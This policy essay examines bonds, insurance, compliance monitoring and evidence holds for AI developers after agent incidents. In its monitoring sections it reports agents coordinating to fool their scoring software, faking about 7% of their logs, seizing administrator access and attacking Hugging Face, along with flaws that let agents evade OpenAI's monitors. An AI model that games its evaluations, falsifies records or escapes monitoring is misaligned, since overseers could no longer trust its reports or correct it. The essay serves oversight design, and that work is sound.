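A developer that breaks an undertaking usually pays nothing until a regulator has proved the breach. With a bond, the developer puts up money or a third party's guarantee before it continues operating, and loses that security if it breaks the undertaking or has to pay for damage.

A bond can compensate victims or deter a breach, and the right amount depends on its purpose. A bond meant to compensate should be as large as the loss that victims might suffer. A bond meant to deter should be large enough to make the breach unprofitable, even if the breach hurts nobody. These amounts can be very different. Skipping a month of monitoring might save a developer $50m and damage nothing, while a routine test worth very little to the developer might wreck a hospital's computers.

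No AI developer appears to have posted a bond or put money in escrow to keep operating during an inquiry, though a confidential arrangement might not have come to light. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes the California, federal and 15-state inquiries into OpenAI, and iDNES.cz's *Kalifornie žaluje OpenAI. Vývoj nových modelů podle ní ohrožuje veřejnost* covers California's lawsuit. Neither mentions financial security. The precedents for such arrangements come from other industries.

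### How the money moves

| Form | Who pays in | Who holds the money | What releases it | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The developer | A regulator or court | The condition ends without a breach | A finding that the developer broke the condition |
| Surety bond | The developer pays a fee to a guarantor | The guarantor, until someone claims | The guarantee lapses when the condition ends, but the fee is gone | A breach, after which the guarantor pays and then bills the developer |
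| Escrow | The developer | A neutral party, such as a bank | An event named in advance, such as an evaluator's report | Another named event, such as a victim's proven claim |
| Insurance | The developer pays a premium | The insurer | Nothing, because the premium buys cover for a period | The insurer pays if the policy covers the loss |
| Daily penalty | Nobody, in advance | Nobody | The bill stops growing when the developer complies | Each further day of breach |

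With both a surety bond and an insurance policy, a financial company promises to pay, but a surety that pays the regulator can claim the money back from the developer. An insurer normally can't reclaim a payout from its own customer. An insured developer therefore has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can reduce harm overall if the insurer monitors the customer, charges more for greater risk and leaves the customer with part of each loss. Insurance is therefore a reasonable way to pay victims, but it is a bad way to deter breaches, so a regulator should forbid a developer to insure the money it would forfeit. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already forbids firms to insure against its fines.

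Daily penalties suit continuing breaches, such as failing to hand over logs. Under EU competition law, the Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it defies an interim order. Daily penalties are less suited to a short, dangerous breach, because a developer that runs a forbidden test for one afternoon would owe only one day's penalty.

### Ships, mines and driverless cars

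Under the law of the sea, a country that arrests a foreign fishing boat in its waters must release it promptly once the owner posts a "reasonable bond". If the two sides disagree about the amount, the country where the boat is registered can go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which deals only with the release and leaves the alleged offence to the national courts.

Australia arrested the *Volga*, a Russian-registered boat, in 2002 on suspicion of illegally catching Patagonian toothfish. It asked for a bond of A$3,332,500, and the owner offered A$500,000. Australia's figure consisted of A$1,920,000 for the boat, fuel and equipment; A$412,500 for possible fines against the crew; and A$1,000,000 to ensure the boat carried a tracking device and obeyed conservation rules until the case was over.

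In ITLOS's *"Volga" (Judgment)* (2002), issued three weeks after Russia applied, the judges allowed only the first part of the security Australia had demanded for releasing the ship. They found a bond for the crew unnecessary because an Australian court had already let them go home on bail. They also rejected the A$1,000,000 that Australia called a "good behaviour bond", because the treaty provides for security against offences already alleged, not future ones. The owner could give the security as a guarantee from a bank in Australia or one with arrangements there. Australia had also sold the catch for A$1,932,579 and was holding the money in trust for whoever won, an arrangement equivalent to escrow.

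The ruling helps AI regulators decide the amount and form of a bond. The tribunal considered the gravity of the alleged offence, the possible penalties and the value of the ship and cargo, and it required a guarantor from which Australia could collect. But it refused to allow what an AI regulator most needs, a sum that the company loses if it misbehaves during the inquiry. The judges were interpreting one treaty, and they declined to decide whether Australia could demand good behaviour under its other powers. An AI law could authorise a good-behaviour bond, but it would have to do so explicitly.

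Mining regulators take bonds against future conduct. The US Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires a coal company to post a bond before it digs. The regulator sets the amount at what the government would have to spend to restore the land if the company abandoned it. The company can recover up to 60% of the bond once it has refilled and reshaped the pit, more after it has replanted the land, and the rest only when the plants have survived for at least five years, or ten in dry regions.

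Releasing the bond in stages would also suit AI. A developer could recover part of it after passing a containment test and the rest after several months without a breach. The method for setting the amount is harder to copy, because it relies on an engineer's estimate of the cost of moving a known quantity of earth, and nobody can measure the damage that an agent has yet to do.

Coal mining also shows the risk of accepting a company's own promise as security. Some states allowed financially strong companies to "self-bond", with no outside guarantor. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest US coal producers, all used self-bonds and filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. The companies eventually arranged outside cover, but for months the states had little security beyond the companies' word.

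California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they could pay a court judgment of $5m for injury, death or property damage, according to the 2024 rules reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. They can use insurance, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance, but not a cash deposit. They must do this before testing starts, so the rule is closer to a licence condition than an interim one. The security compensates victims but doesn't punish breaches of the testing rules. The amount may be too low for a single serious injury, since Cruise reportedly paid between $8m and $12m to the woman its car dragged in 2023.

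### The bond that protects the developer

In American courts, a party seeking an order to restrain a company may have to post a bond to protect that company. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party seeking a preliminary injunction to provide security for the losses of anyone later found to have been wrongly restrained. Crouch (2026), in *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer*, describes the bond as a price on the risk that the judge's early forecast of the winner is wrong.

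In the early 1990s Nintendo obtained an injunction against Galoob, a toy company whose Game Genie let players alter Nintendo's games. Galoob then won the case and collected the whole $15m bond. According to LexPlug's *Nintendo of America, Inc. v. Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. Case Brief*, the appeals court held that a wrongly restrained company is presumed to be entitled to recover its provable losses, up to the amount of the bond. The Second Circuit confirmed in *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc* (2014) that a judge must first find that the restraint was wrongful.

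This rule could make it very expensive for a victim to restrain an AI developer. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $70bn a year, a figure the company has not confirmed. At that rate, stopping all its sales for one week would cost it about $1.3bn, and few victims could post security for even a small part of that. A judge can set a lower amount, but the rule still gives a private applicant a reason to ask for a narrow order. For example, a ban on running hacking tests without safeguards would cost OpenAI little, so the bond could be small.

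The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, as published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, exempt the United States and its agencies from giving security for an injunction, but the exemption doesn't mention states. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the case is in a Florida court, the state's rules let the judge waive the bond for public bodies. Without a bond, OpenAI would have no fund to claim from if the court later decided the order was wrong.

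### Setting a deterrent amount

A developer that cares only about money will comply with a condition if it expects to forfeit more than it expects to gain from a breach. The expected forfeit is the size of the bond multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose a developer could earn $120m by secretly restarting a training run, and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out. A $120m bond would cost the developer only $60m on average, so the breach would still be profitable. To deter it, the bond must exceed $120m ÷ 0.5, or $240m.

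| Chance that the regulator detects the breach | Forfeit needed to deter a gain of $120m |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than $133m |
| 50% | More than $240m |
| 25% | More than $480m |
| 10% | More than $1.2bn |

The chance in the table should be the chance that the regulator both detects the breach and wins any dispute about it. If it detects half of all breaches but loses a fifth of the resulting cases, the chance falls to 40% and the bond rises to $300m. Better monitoring reduces the bond needed, and often costs both sides less than arranging a larger guarantee.

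For a developer that keeps its word, the $240m bond is not very expensive. If a surety charged 2% a year, a ten-week guarantee would cost about $900,000. A cash deposit would cost $4.6m over the same period, at a 10% annual cost of capital, because the developer couldn't use the money in the meantime. These rates are illustrative, and a surety might charge far more until it had experience with AI developers.

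In September an OpenAI model reached the internet through a configuration error. If OpenAI had posted a $240m bond against any such escape, it would have lost the money over a mistake that gained it nothing. Like an automatic full stop, a rule that strict would give the company a reason to hide accidents, so the regulator could take less of the bond when the company reports itself. If a hidden escape has a 50% chance of being discovered, hiding it would cost $120m on average, so the forfeit for an honest report has to be below $120m to make reporting cheaper. But a company that broke the condition on purpose, earned $120m and then confessed would come out ahead. The discount should therefore apply only to accidents, or the company should also have to hand over whatever it gained.

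An official who negotiates a deterrent bond without a statute behind it may not be able to collect on it. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed penalty that is larger than the actual loss, and the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law, applies that principle specifically to bonds. Since a deterrent bond has to work even when a breach harms nobody, the legislature would need to require the company to forfeit the full amount.

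The right amount also depends on the company's revenue. At its reported revenue of $70bn a year, OpenAI earns $5m in about 38 minutes and $240m in about 30 hours. The AI Kill Switch bill's maximum penalty of $20m a day would equal about a tenth of its daily revenue. Trout put the 2025 revenue of Imbue, a small AI developer, at under $10m. A $5m cash deposit would tie up at least six months of that revenue, and a company of that size could run out of money before the inquiry ended.

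Setting the bond as a share of revenue would spread the burden more evenly, but the bond could be out of proportion to the harm a developer might cause. One day's revenue would be about $190m for OpenAI and less than $30,000 for a company the size of Imbue, even if the small company's agent could break into the same hospital. If the bond is meant to deter breaches, it should depend on what the company would gain from one, which is usually less for a small developer. If it is meant to compensate for losses, it should depend on how large they could be, and they may be no smaller when the developer is small.

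### Losses larger than the company

The economist Steven Shavell described the main weakness of liability as a deterrent in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't lose more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent losses that exceed its assets. Suppose a developer with $2bn runs a test that has a 2% chance of causing $10bn of damage, and $60m of monitoring would cut the chance to 1%. The monitoring would prevent $100m of expected damage, so it is worth buying. But it would save the developer only $20m, because the developer can't lose more than its $2bn. The developer will therefore run the test without monitoring, and the victims will bear most of any loss.

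A bond helps with part of this problem by setting money aside before the company can spend it or other creditors can claim it. But it doesn't create new money, and a surety that expects to bill the developer for any payout won't guarantee $10bn for a company worth $2bn. Insurance can add outside money because the insurer pools the developer's premiums with those of many other customers.

Trout assessed which developers could pay a liability of $20bn, which he considers the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, while most of the startups probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might raise the money if the accident didn't scare off investors. His figures date from 2025, and both companies have grown very quickly since. At its reported rate, OpenAI takes in $20bn of revenue in less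 than four months, but it has also been spending heavily.

Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. He thinks neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave differently if his company had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash, because both are racing to dominate a market they consider decisive for humanity. This argument rests on intuition, and Trout works for a company that insures AI, but it weakens the case for any deterrent that works through money alone. It applies more to rare disasters, which executives may dismiss, than to forfeiting money for breaking a rule that an inspector checks every week.

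### What insurers will cover

The AI insurance on sale in 2026 covers far less than Trout's ceiling. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50m of cover for errors by AI models, about a fifth of the $240m bond in the example. Specialist AI insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no one sells it.

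Ordinary business policies may not fill the gap. Trout expects existing policies to cover most everyday AI mistakes, such as invented facts, but to exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected that these exclusions would cause uncertainty and disputes, and said it would advise clients to go elsewhere. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, but its clients would also face that uncertainty after an accident.

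The Hugging Face attack shows where insurance disputes would arise. The law firm Stewarts suggests in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a victim's cyber policy may well pay, because such policies usually cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program gained it. The developer is in a weaker position because its cyber policy won't automatically cover an attack on someone else, and its professional liability policy generally requires a claimant to allege that the company itself did something wrong. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* adds that insurers wrote current policies without fully autonomous systems in mind, so it is unclear whether an agent's own actions count as an insured event.

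A regulator that accepts insurance as security should read the policy, not just the certificate. The policy should explicitly cover unauthorised actions by AI agents, include testing and internal use, and require the insurer to notify the regulator before cancelling. Many developers would be unable to find such a policy with a useful amount of coverage. An insurer might refuse because it found the developer's controls inadequate, or only because it had no data on any developer's controls, so a regulator shouldn't treat a refusal as proof of danger.

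Even a small policy can be useful because insurers often run simulated tests of an AI system before covering it, and can make safeguards a condition of the policy. Trout would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. He would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone, since that brings in no outside money or judgement. A joint insurer would take far longer to set up than an inquiry lasts, so it could support interim conditions only if it existed before the incident.

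Insurance can also discourage candour. David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover executives personally if staff had reported a safety problem under the White House Accord. He meant this to strengthen a voluntary agreement, but the risk of losing cover would give executives a reason to prefer that staff not report problems in writing.

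### Objections to relying on money

Money can't undo a death or recover a model's weights once outsiders have copied them. A bond can still discourage a developer from breaching its operating conditions in ways that might lead to such harm, but an official shouldn't accept one instead of ordering the developer to stop when a repeat of the incident could plausibly kill people and conditions wouldn't reliably prevent it.

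Causation is hard to prove when several companies contributed to an incident. In the hacking tests that Anthropic disclosed in July, its model did the damage, but an outside testing company had left the internet connection open. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* warns that responsibility in such cases splits between the developer, the testing company and the customer, and that their insurance may have gaps where responsibility splits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers' public safety commitments can help a court decide what reasonable care required, so a victim who sues might still win, but the lawsuit could take years.

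The regulator can avoid much of this argument by tying the forfeit to the breach instead of the damage. If the condition requires monitoring on every test, the developer loses the money when the logs record an unmonitored test, whoever left the connection open. Victims need a different rule, and Trout favours making one party pay without proof of fault. That party could then recover a share from the others. Money in escrow could pay victims on the same basis while the companies argued.

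A developer may also see a bond as the price of breaking the rule. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that after some Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, about twice as many came late, apparently because they felt they were now paying for the extra time. That fine was small compared with a $240m forfeit, but a rich developer in a race might make the same calculation. A developer that breaches the conditions should therefore lose its permission to continue the work as well as its money, and should have to post a new bond before anyone considers letting it resume.

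The regulator should not keep forfeited funds. If they paid for its budget, it would have a financial interest in finding breaches, and the developer would raise that conflict on appeal.

### Conditions that a bond can support

A bond works best when an inspector can establish a breach from a record, such as logs that show whether monitoring was on. If the condition were vaguer, a guarantor would either refuse to back it or charge enough to cover years of litigation.

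If the bond is meant to pay victims, someone also has to be able to estimate the loss. The Medicare break-in would have suited this kind of bond, because most of the cost was probably staff time, investigators' fees and server repairs. A few million dollars in escrow could have paid those bills without a lawsuit. Nobody could produce a comparable estimate for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

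The guarantor must be able to pay when the developer can't. A promise from the developer's parent company doesn't meet this requirement, and one from a cloud supplier that has invested heavily in the developer may not either, because a serious AI accident could hurt the guarantor and the developer at once. A bank or insurer with little money invested in AI is safer.

A guarantee from a local bank could also help a country whose regulator has no power over an American data centre, since the regulator could collect from the bank. But Australia could demand security for the *Volga* because it was holding the boat. Australia holds nothing of OpenAI's except access to Australian customers, and a developer that valued that access at less than the bond could leave the market instead of posting it.

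## Monitoring compliance and preserving evidence

A regulator can collect a bond only if it can prove that the developer broke a condition, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Outsiders can gather evidence by reading the developer's logs, receiving live alerts, running surprise tests or placing inspectors inside the company. A court or regulator can also appoint a monitor with the power to demand answers.

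| Method | Access it needs | What a developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Records of networks, jobs and approvals | Work on systems that keep no logs, and entries that staff or agents have altered |
| Live monitoring | A copy of every alert, and a list of the jobs the monitor covers | Jobs outside the monitor, and harm it doesn't recognise |
| Spot tests | Test accounts, or a session on site without notice | Anything the tester didn't try, and a model that behaves better when it detects a test |
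| Resident inspectors | Badges, laptops, internal tools and free contact with staff | Private conversations, and projects nobody mentions to them |
| Appointed monitor | Power to demand documents and interview staff | Whatever the monitor doesn't know to ask for |

### What each method can catch

Logs work well for checking compliance with precise rules, such as a ban on internet access, because a forbidden connection usually leaves a record. The developer's systems should copy each entry, as soon as they write it, to storage that the developer's staff and agents can't edit. A regulator that gets logs only on request has to trust the developer's choice of what to hand over.

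An inspector can't check every job, so would check a random sample. Suppose 6% of a developer's jobs run without the monitoring that a condition requires. An inspector who picks 50 jobs at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But if the developer hides a single forbidden run among 10,000 jobs, the same sample has only a 0.5% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore better at finding careless developers than dishonest ones. An inspector who suspects a secret run needs records from outside the job list, such as those of a data centre's chip use.

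Live monitoring can alert a regulator to a breach early enough to limit the damage, but only if the software detects the behaviour. OpenAI's monitors rely on a model's written reasoning. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in early September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A monitoring condition could therefore weaken when the developer adopts a new model, even if the monitor stays the same.

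The results of spot tests depend on the testers' skill and time. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. A shorter test might have missed this attack.

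Resident inspectors can ask about things that never appear in a log. The largest American banks have government examiners on site, but they don't always see everything. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6bn on trades by its London office. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had left the portfolio out of routine reports to its examiners, and that the examiners had accepted the incomplete reports.

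An appointed monitor can make legally enforceable requests, but the company can fight the appointment. After a federal judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices, she appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to check how the company complied with competition law. Apple disputed his fees and his requests for interviews, and asked the courts to remove him. The appeals court did not issue its final refusal until May 2015. A dispute that long would outlast most AI inquiries, so an order should list the monitor's rights in advance and keep them in force during any appeal.

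### The August inquiry at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack provides the fullest public account of what outsiders can learn inside an AI developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* appeared on 26 August 2026. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but could ask for data.

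The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. An official deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume testing would have needed answers to the omitted questions. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

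The investigators found that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents set up a message board and used it to organise large projects to fool the software that scored them. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring software worked.

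The agents also studied how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts (the logs of what each agent wrote and did) contained faked entries. The fakes that investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that an agent had altered its logs without being detected. An inspector checking a developer's logs should therefore compare them with records from a system the agents can't reach.

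OpenAI first gave investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators would have had less than a quarter of that material if they had made only the single two-day visit originally planned. METR estimated that the final set still covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

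Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have detected them. A regulator should have another developer's model repeat at least part of such an analysis.

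METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls during drafting. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

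### The October findings

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the software that monitors AI agents inside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff and worked on company devices that never left the building.

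The groups published a summary on 22 October. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitor, they found another that might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass their restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. The researchers also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI would have breached any condition that required it to monitor all that traffic, perhaps without knowing it.

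These findings describe the system as of 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise. METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs OpenAI says it made since, so the public has only the company's word for them. Under an interim condition, a regulator should count a flaw as fixed only after the people who found it have retried the attack on the repaired system. That would probably take days, since they already know how the attack works.

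OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The groups had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI removed. Some secrecy is sensible while a flaw is unfixed, which is a reason to give the full report to a regulator, who could act on it without publishing it.

### Embedded evaluators since September

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer for weeks or months. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed admitting them, and his company pledged to do so. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit them and give them "employee-like access".

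Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish without Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design.

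Anthropic had wider rights to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

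OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, was due to begin a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests in early December.

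The terms are narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

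Contact with staff is the most disputed term. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

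Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and argues that OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible groups but hasn't kept Altman's promise. Transluce's own description supports his argument. OpenAI may still widen the access, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027.

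Employees may also hesitate to call an evaluator because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company accused them of passing sensitive information to outsiders, including an external review group, without following its procedures. The researchers say they acted within their duties.

These evaluators are studying how models behave over weeks or months. The published terms include no duty to tell a regulator when the developer breaks a condition. A regulator that wanted to use the evaluators as monitors would have to add that duty, along with access to unreleased models and the right to speak privately to any employee.

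### Repair and evidence

After an incident, the developer needs to fix the system quickly, but the fix can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act addresses part of this conflict. After reporting a serious incident involving a high-risk system, a company must investigate without delay and take corrective action, but during its investigation it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect later analysis of the causes.

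The company must inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission, so it can send a message and start the repair minutes later. The rule is a weak way to preserve evidence because it doesn't require the company to keep a copy of the old version. A company might also argue that an urgent patch is a repair, not part of an investigation, so the restriction doesn't apply. No court appears to have settled the point, and the Act's main duties on high-risk systems won't apply before December 2027.

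American aviation rules require an airline to preserve the wreckage after a crash until investigators take charge of it. The airline may move the wreckage only to rescue people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public, and should first photograph, sketch or describe its original position if possible. AI developers can preserve evidence more easily, because they can make an exact copy of a model and then repair the original.

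In July OpenAI did some of this without a regulator. It shut down and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls while it patched the flaws. But it did not copy the agents' message board until 20 July, a week after the attack. By 19 July the agents had gained administrator access to the machines hosting the board, so they could have altered it. METR thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

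The sealed model also became useless to the investigators because METR could not run it. An evidence hold should therefore keep one copy that investigators can test on an isolated network.

### A workable sequence

An official could require a developer to take these steps in order:

1. **Limit access.** The developer cuts the model's connections and revokes its accounts. If possible it freezes the machines instead of switching them off, because switching them off erases their working memory.
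2. **Save the evidence.** It copies the weights, the model's instructions, the software and filters around it, the test and its scoring program, and the logs from before, during and after the incident.
3. **Seal the copies.** It calculates a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and sends the codes to the regulator.
4. **Record the change.** It writes down what it will alter, why and on whose approval, and tells the regulator.
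5. **Patch the system.** It then runs the old and new versions through the same trials on an isolated network to see whether the patch works.

Copying the weights need not delay the repair much. A two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits a second. If an agent is still attacking a hospital, the developer should first stop it by whatever means work, then record what evidence was destroyed in the process.

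Saving the model's weights is not enough, because the July attack involved hundreds of agents that exchanged tools and ideas, and one copy running alone might never attack anything. Some of the evidence is also outside the developer's control. OpenAI's agents used public websites to store files and relay traffic, and those sites may delete their records on their own schedules. The regulator should ask the sites on the first day to preserve these records.

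The hold should begin automatically with the first severe alert. American companies already have a legal duty to preserve records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records and they are lost for good, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge can also tell a jury to presume that the lost records were damaging, but only if the company meant to keep them from its opponent. These penalties come too late to save the evidence, and 15 state attorneys general did not tell OpenAI to preserve its records until early August.

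### Scale, privacy and trade secrets

OpenAI has spoken of 50 petabytes of logs, or 50 million gigabytes. Copying them over a connection of ten gigabits a second would take about 15 months. Storing the copy would cost about $1m a month at an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte a month. The regulator should therefore forbid the developer to delete anything, and ask for copies of only the relevant part. METR's inquiry shows how much a search can narrow the material. OpenAI's copy of the message board held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of them began with the two letters the agents put at the front of their messages, and these amounted to roughly 70,000 messages and files.

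A broad hold can harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had asked it to delete. The order to keep new conversations ended that September. If the incident happened during a test, the hold can usually exclude customer data, because the relevant logs come from the developer's own agents. If the incident involves a released model, the regulator could limit the hold to certain dates and accounts, replace names with codes, and set a date for deletion.

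Trade secrets are a better reason for limiting what the public sees than what a regulator sees. Anthropic said it cut parts of METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but a regulator bound by confidentiality could read the removed evidence on the company's premises.

Developers also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These safeguards are sensible, but few people have the skills for this work, and a long ban on joining another developer might deter some of them.

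### Who pays the monitor

A monitor who depends on the developer for income may be reluctant to report a breach. METR and Transluce avoid this by refusing payment, although OpenAI covers their computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz compares its work to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and Goodfire declined.

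Unpaid evaluators need other funding, and a few nonprofits could not staff every inquiry. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm, choose the reviewer and make the firm pay. An AI regulator could do the same, because a monitor's independence depends more on who can appoint and dismiss it than on who pays. The cost could still ruin a small developer, so the regulator might fund monitors through a levy on all developers in proportion to revenue.

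### Limits on using what developers report

Monitoring also depends on what developers tell officials about themselves. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and many of them might never have found out on their own. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed limiting how regulators may use the information developers report, so that fear of penalties doesn't keep them silent.

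Australia has a similar rule for cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, a company can voluntarily tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a serious incident. Officials cannot use that information to pursue the company for most civil breaches. The protection does not cover crimes, and a regulator can still obtain the same facts through its own powers.

A company could use a report to shield itself. California's lawsuit relies on OpenAI's alleged admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If OpenAI had made that admission in a protected report, a broad rule might have kept it out of the case. The rule should protect only the report and leave the underlying logs and emails open to regulators and victims.

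The protection should also leave a regulator free to impose an interim condition on the basis of a report, because a condition is not a penalty and the report may be the regulator's only source of information in the first week. A developer that reports late or leaves out something important should lose the protection. That rule would have given OpenAI a reason to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in sooner than 29 days after its staff recorded it.

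## Tightening, reviewing and lifting conditions

Monitoring can show whether a developer is complying with its conditions, but someone still has to decide whether the conditions are strict enough and when to lift them. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, faced both decisions with the Boeing 737 MAX and 787. It let both aircraft fly again before investigators had finished, once Boeing had shown that it could remove or contain the hazard.

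### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that let the aircraft keep flying, provided pilots followed a revised procedure if the system that tilts the nose up or down ran out of control. The FAA called this an interim action and told Boeing to fix the flight software. Boeing was still working on the fix when a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

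The condition depended on pilots recognising and correcting the fault in time. According to FAA (2020), the data from both accidents showed that the crews could not do this. A condition that relies on a developer's staff to respond to an alarm has the same weakness.

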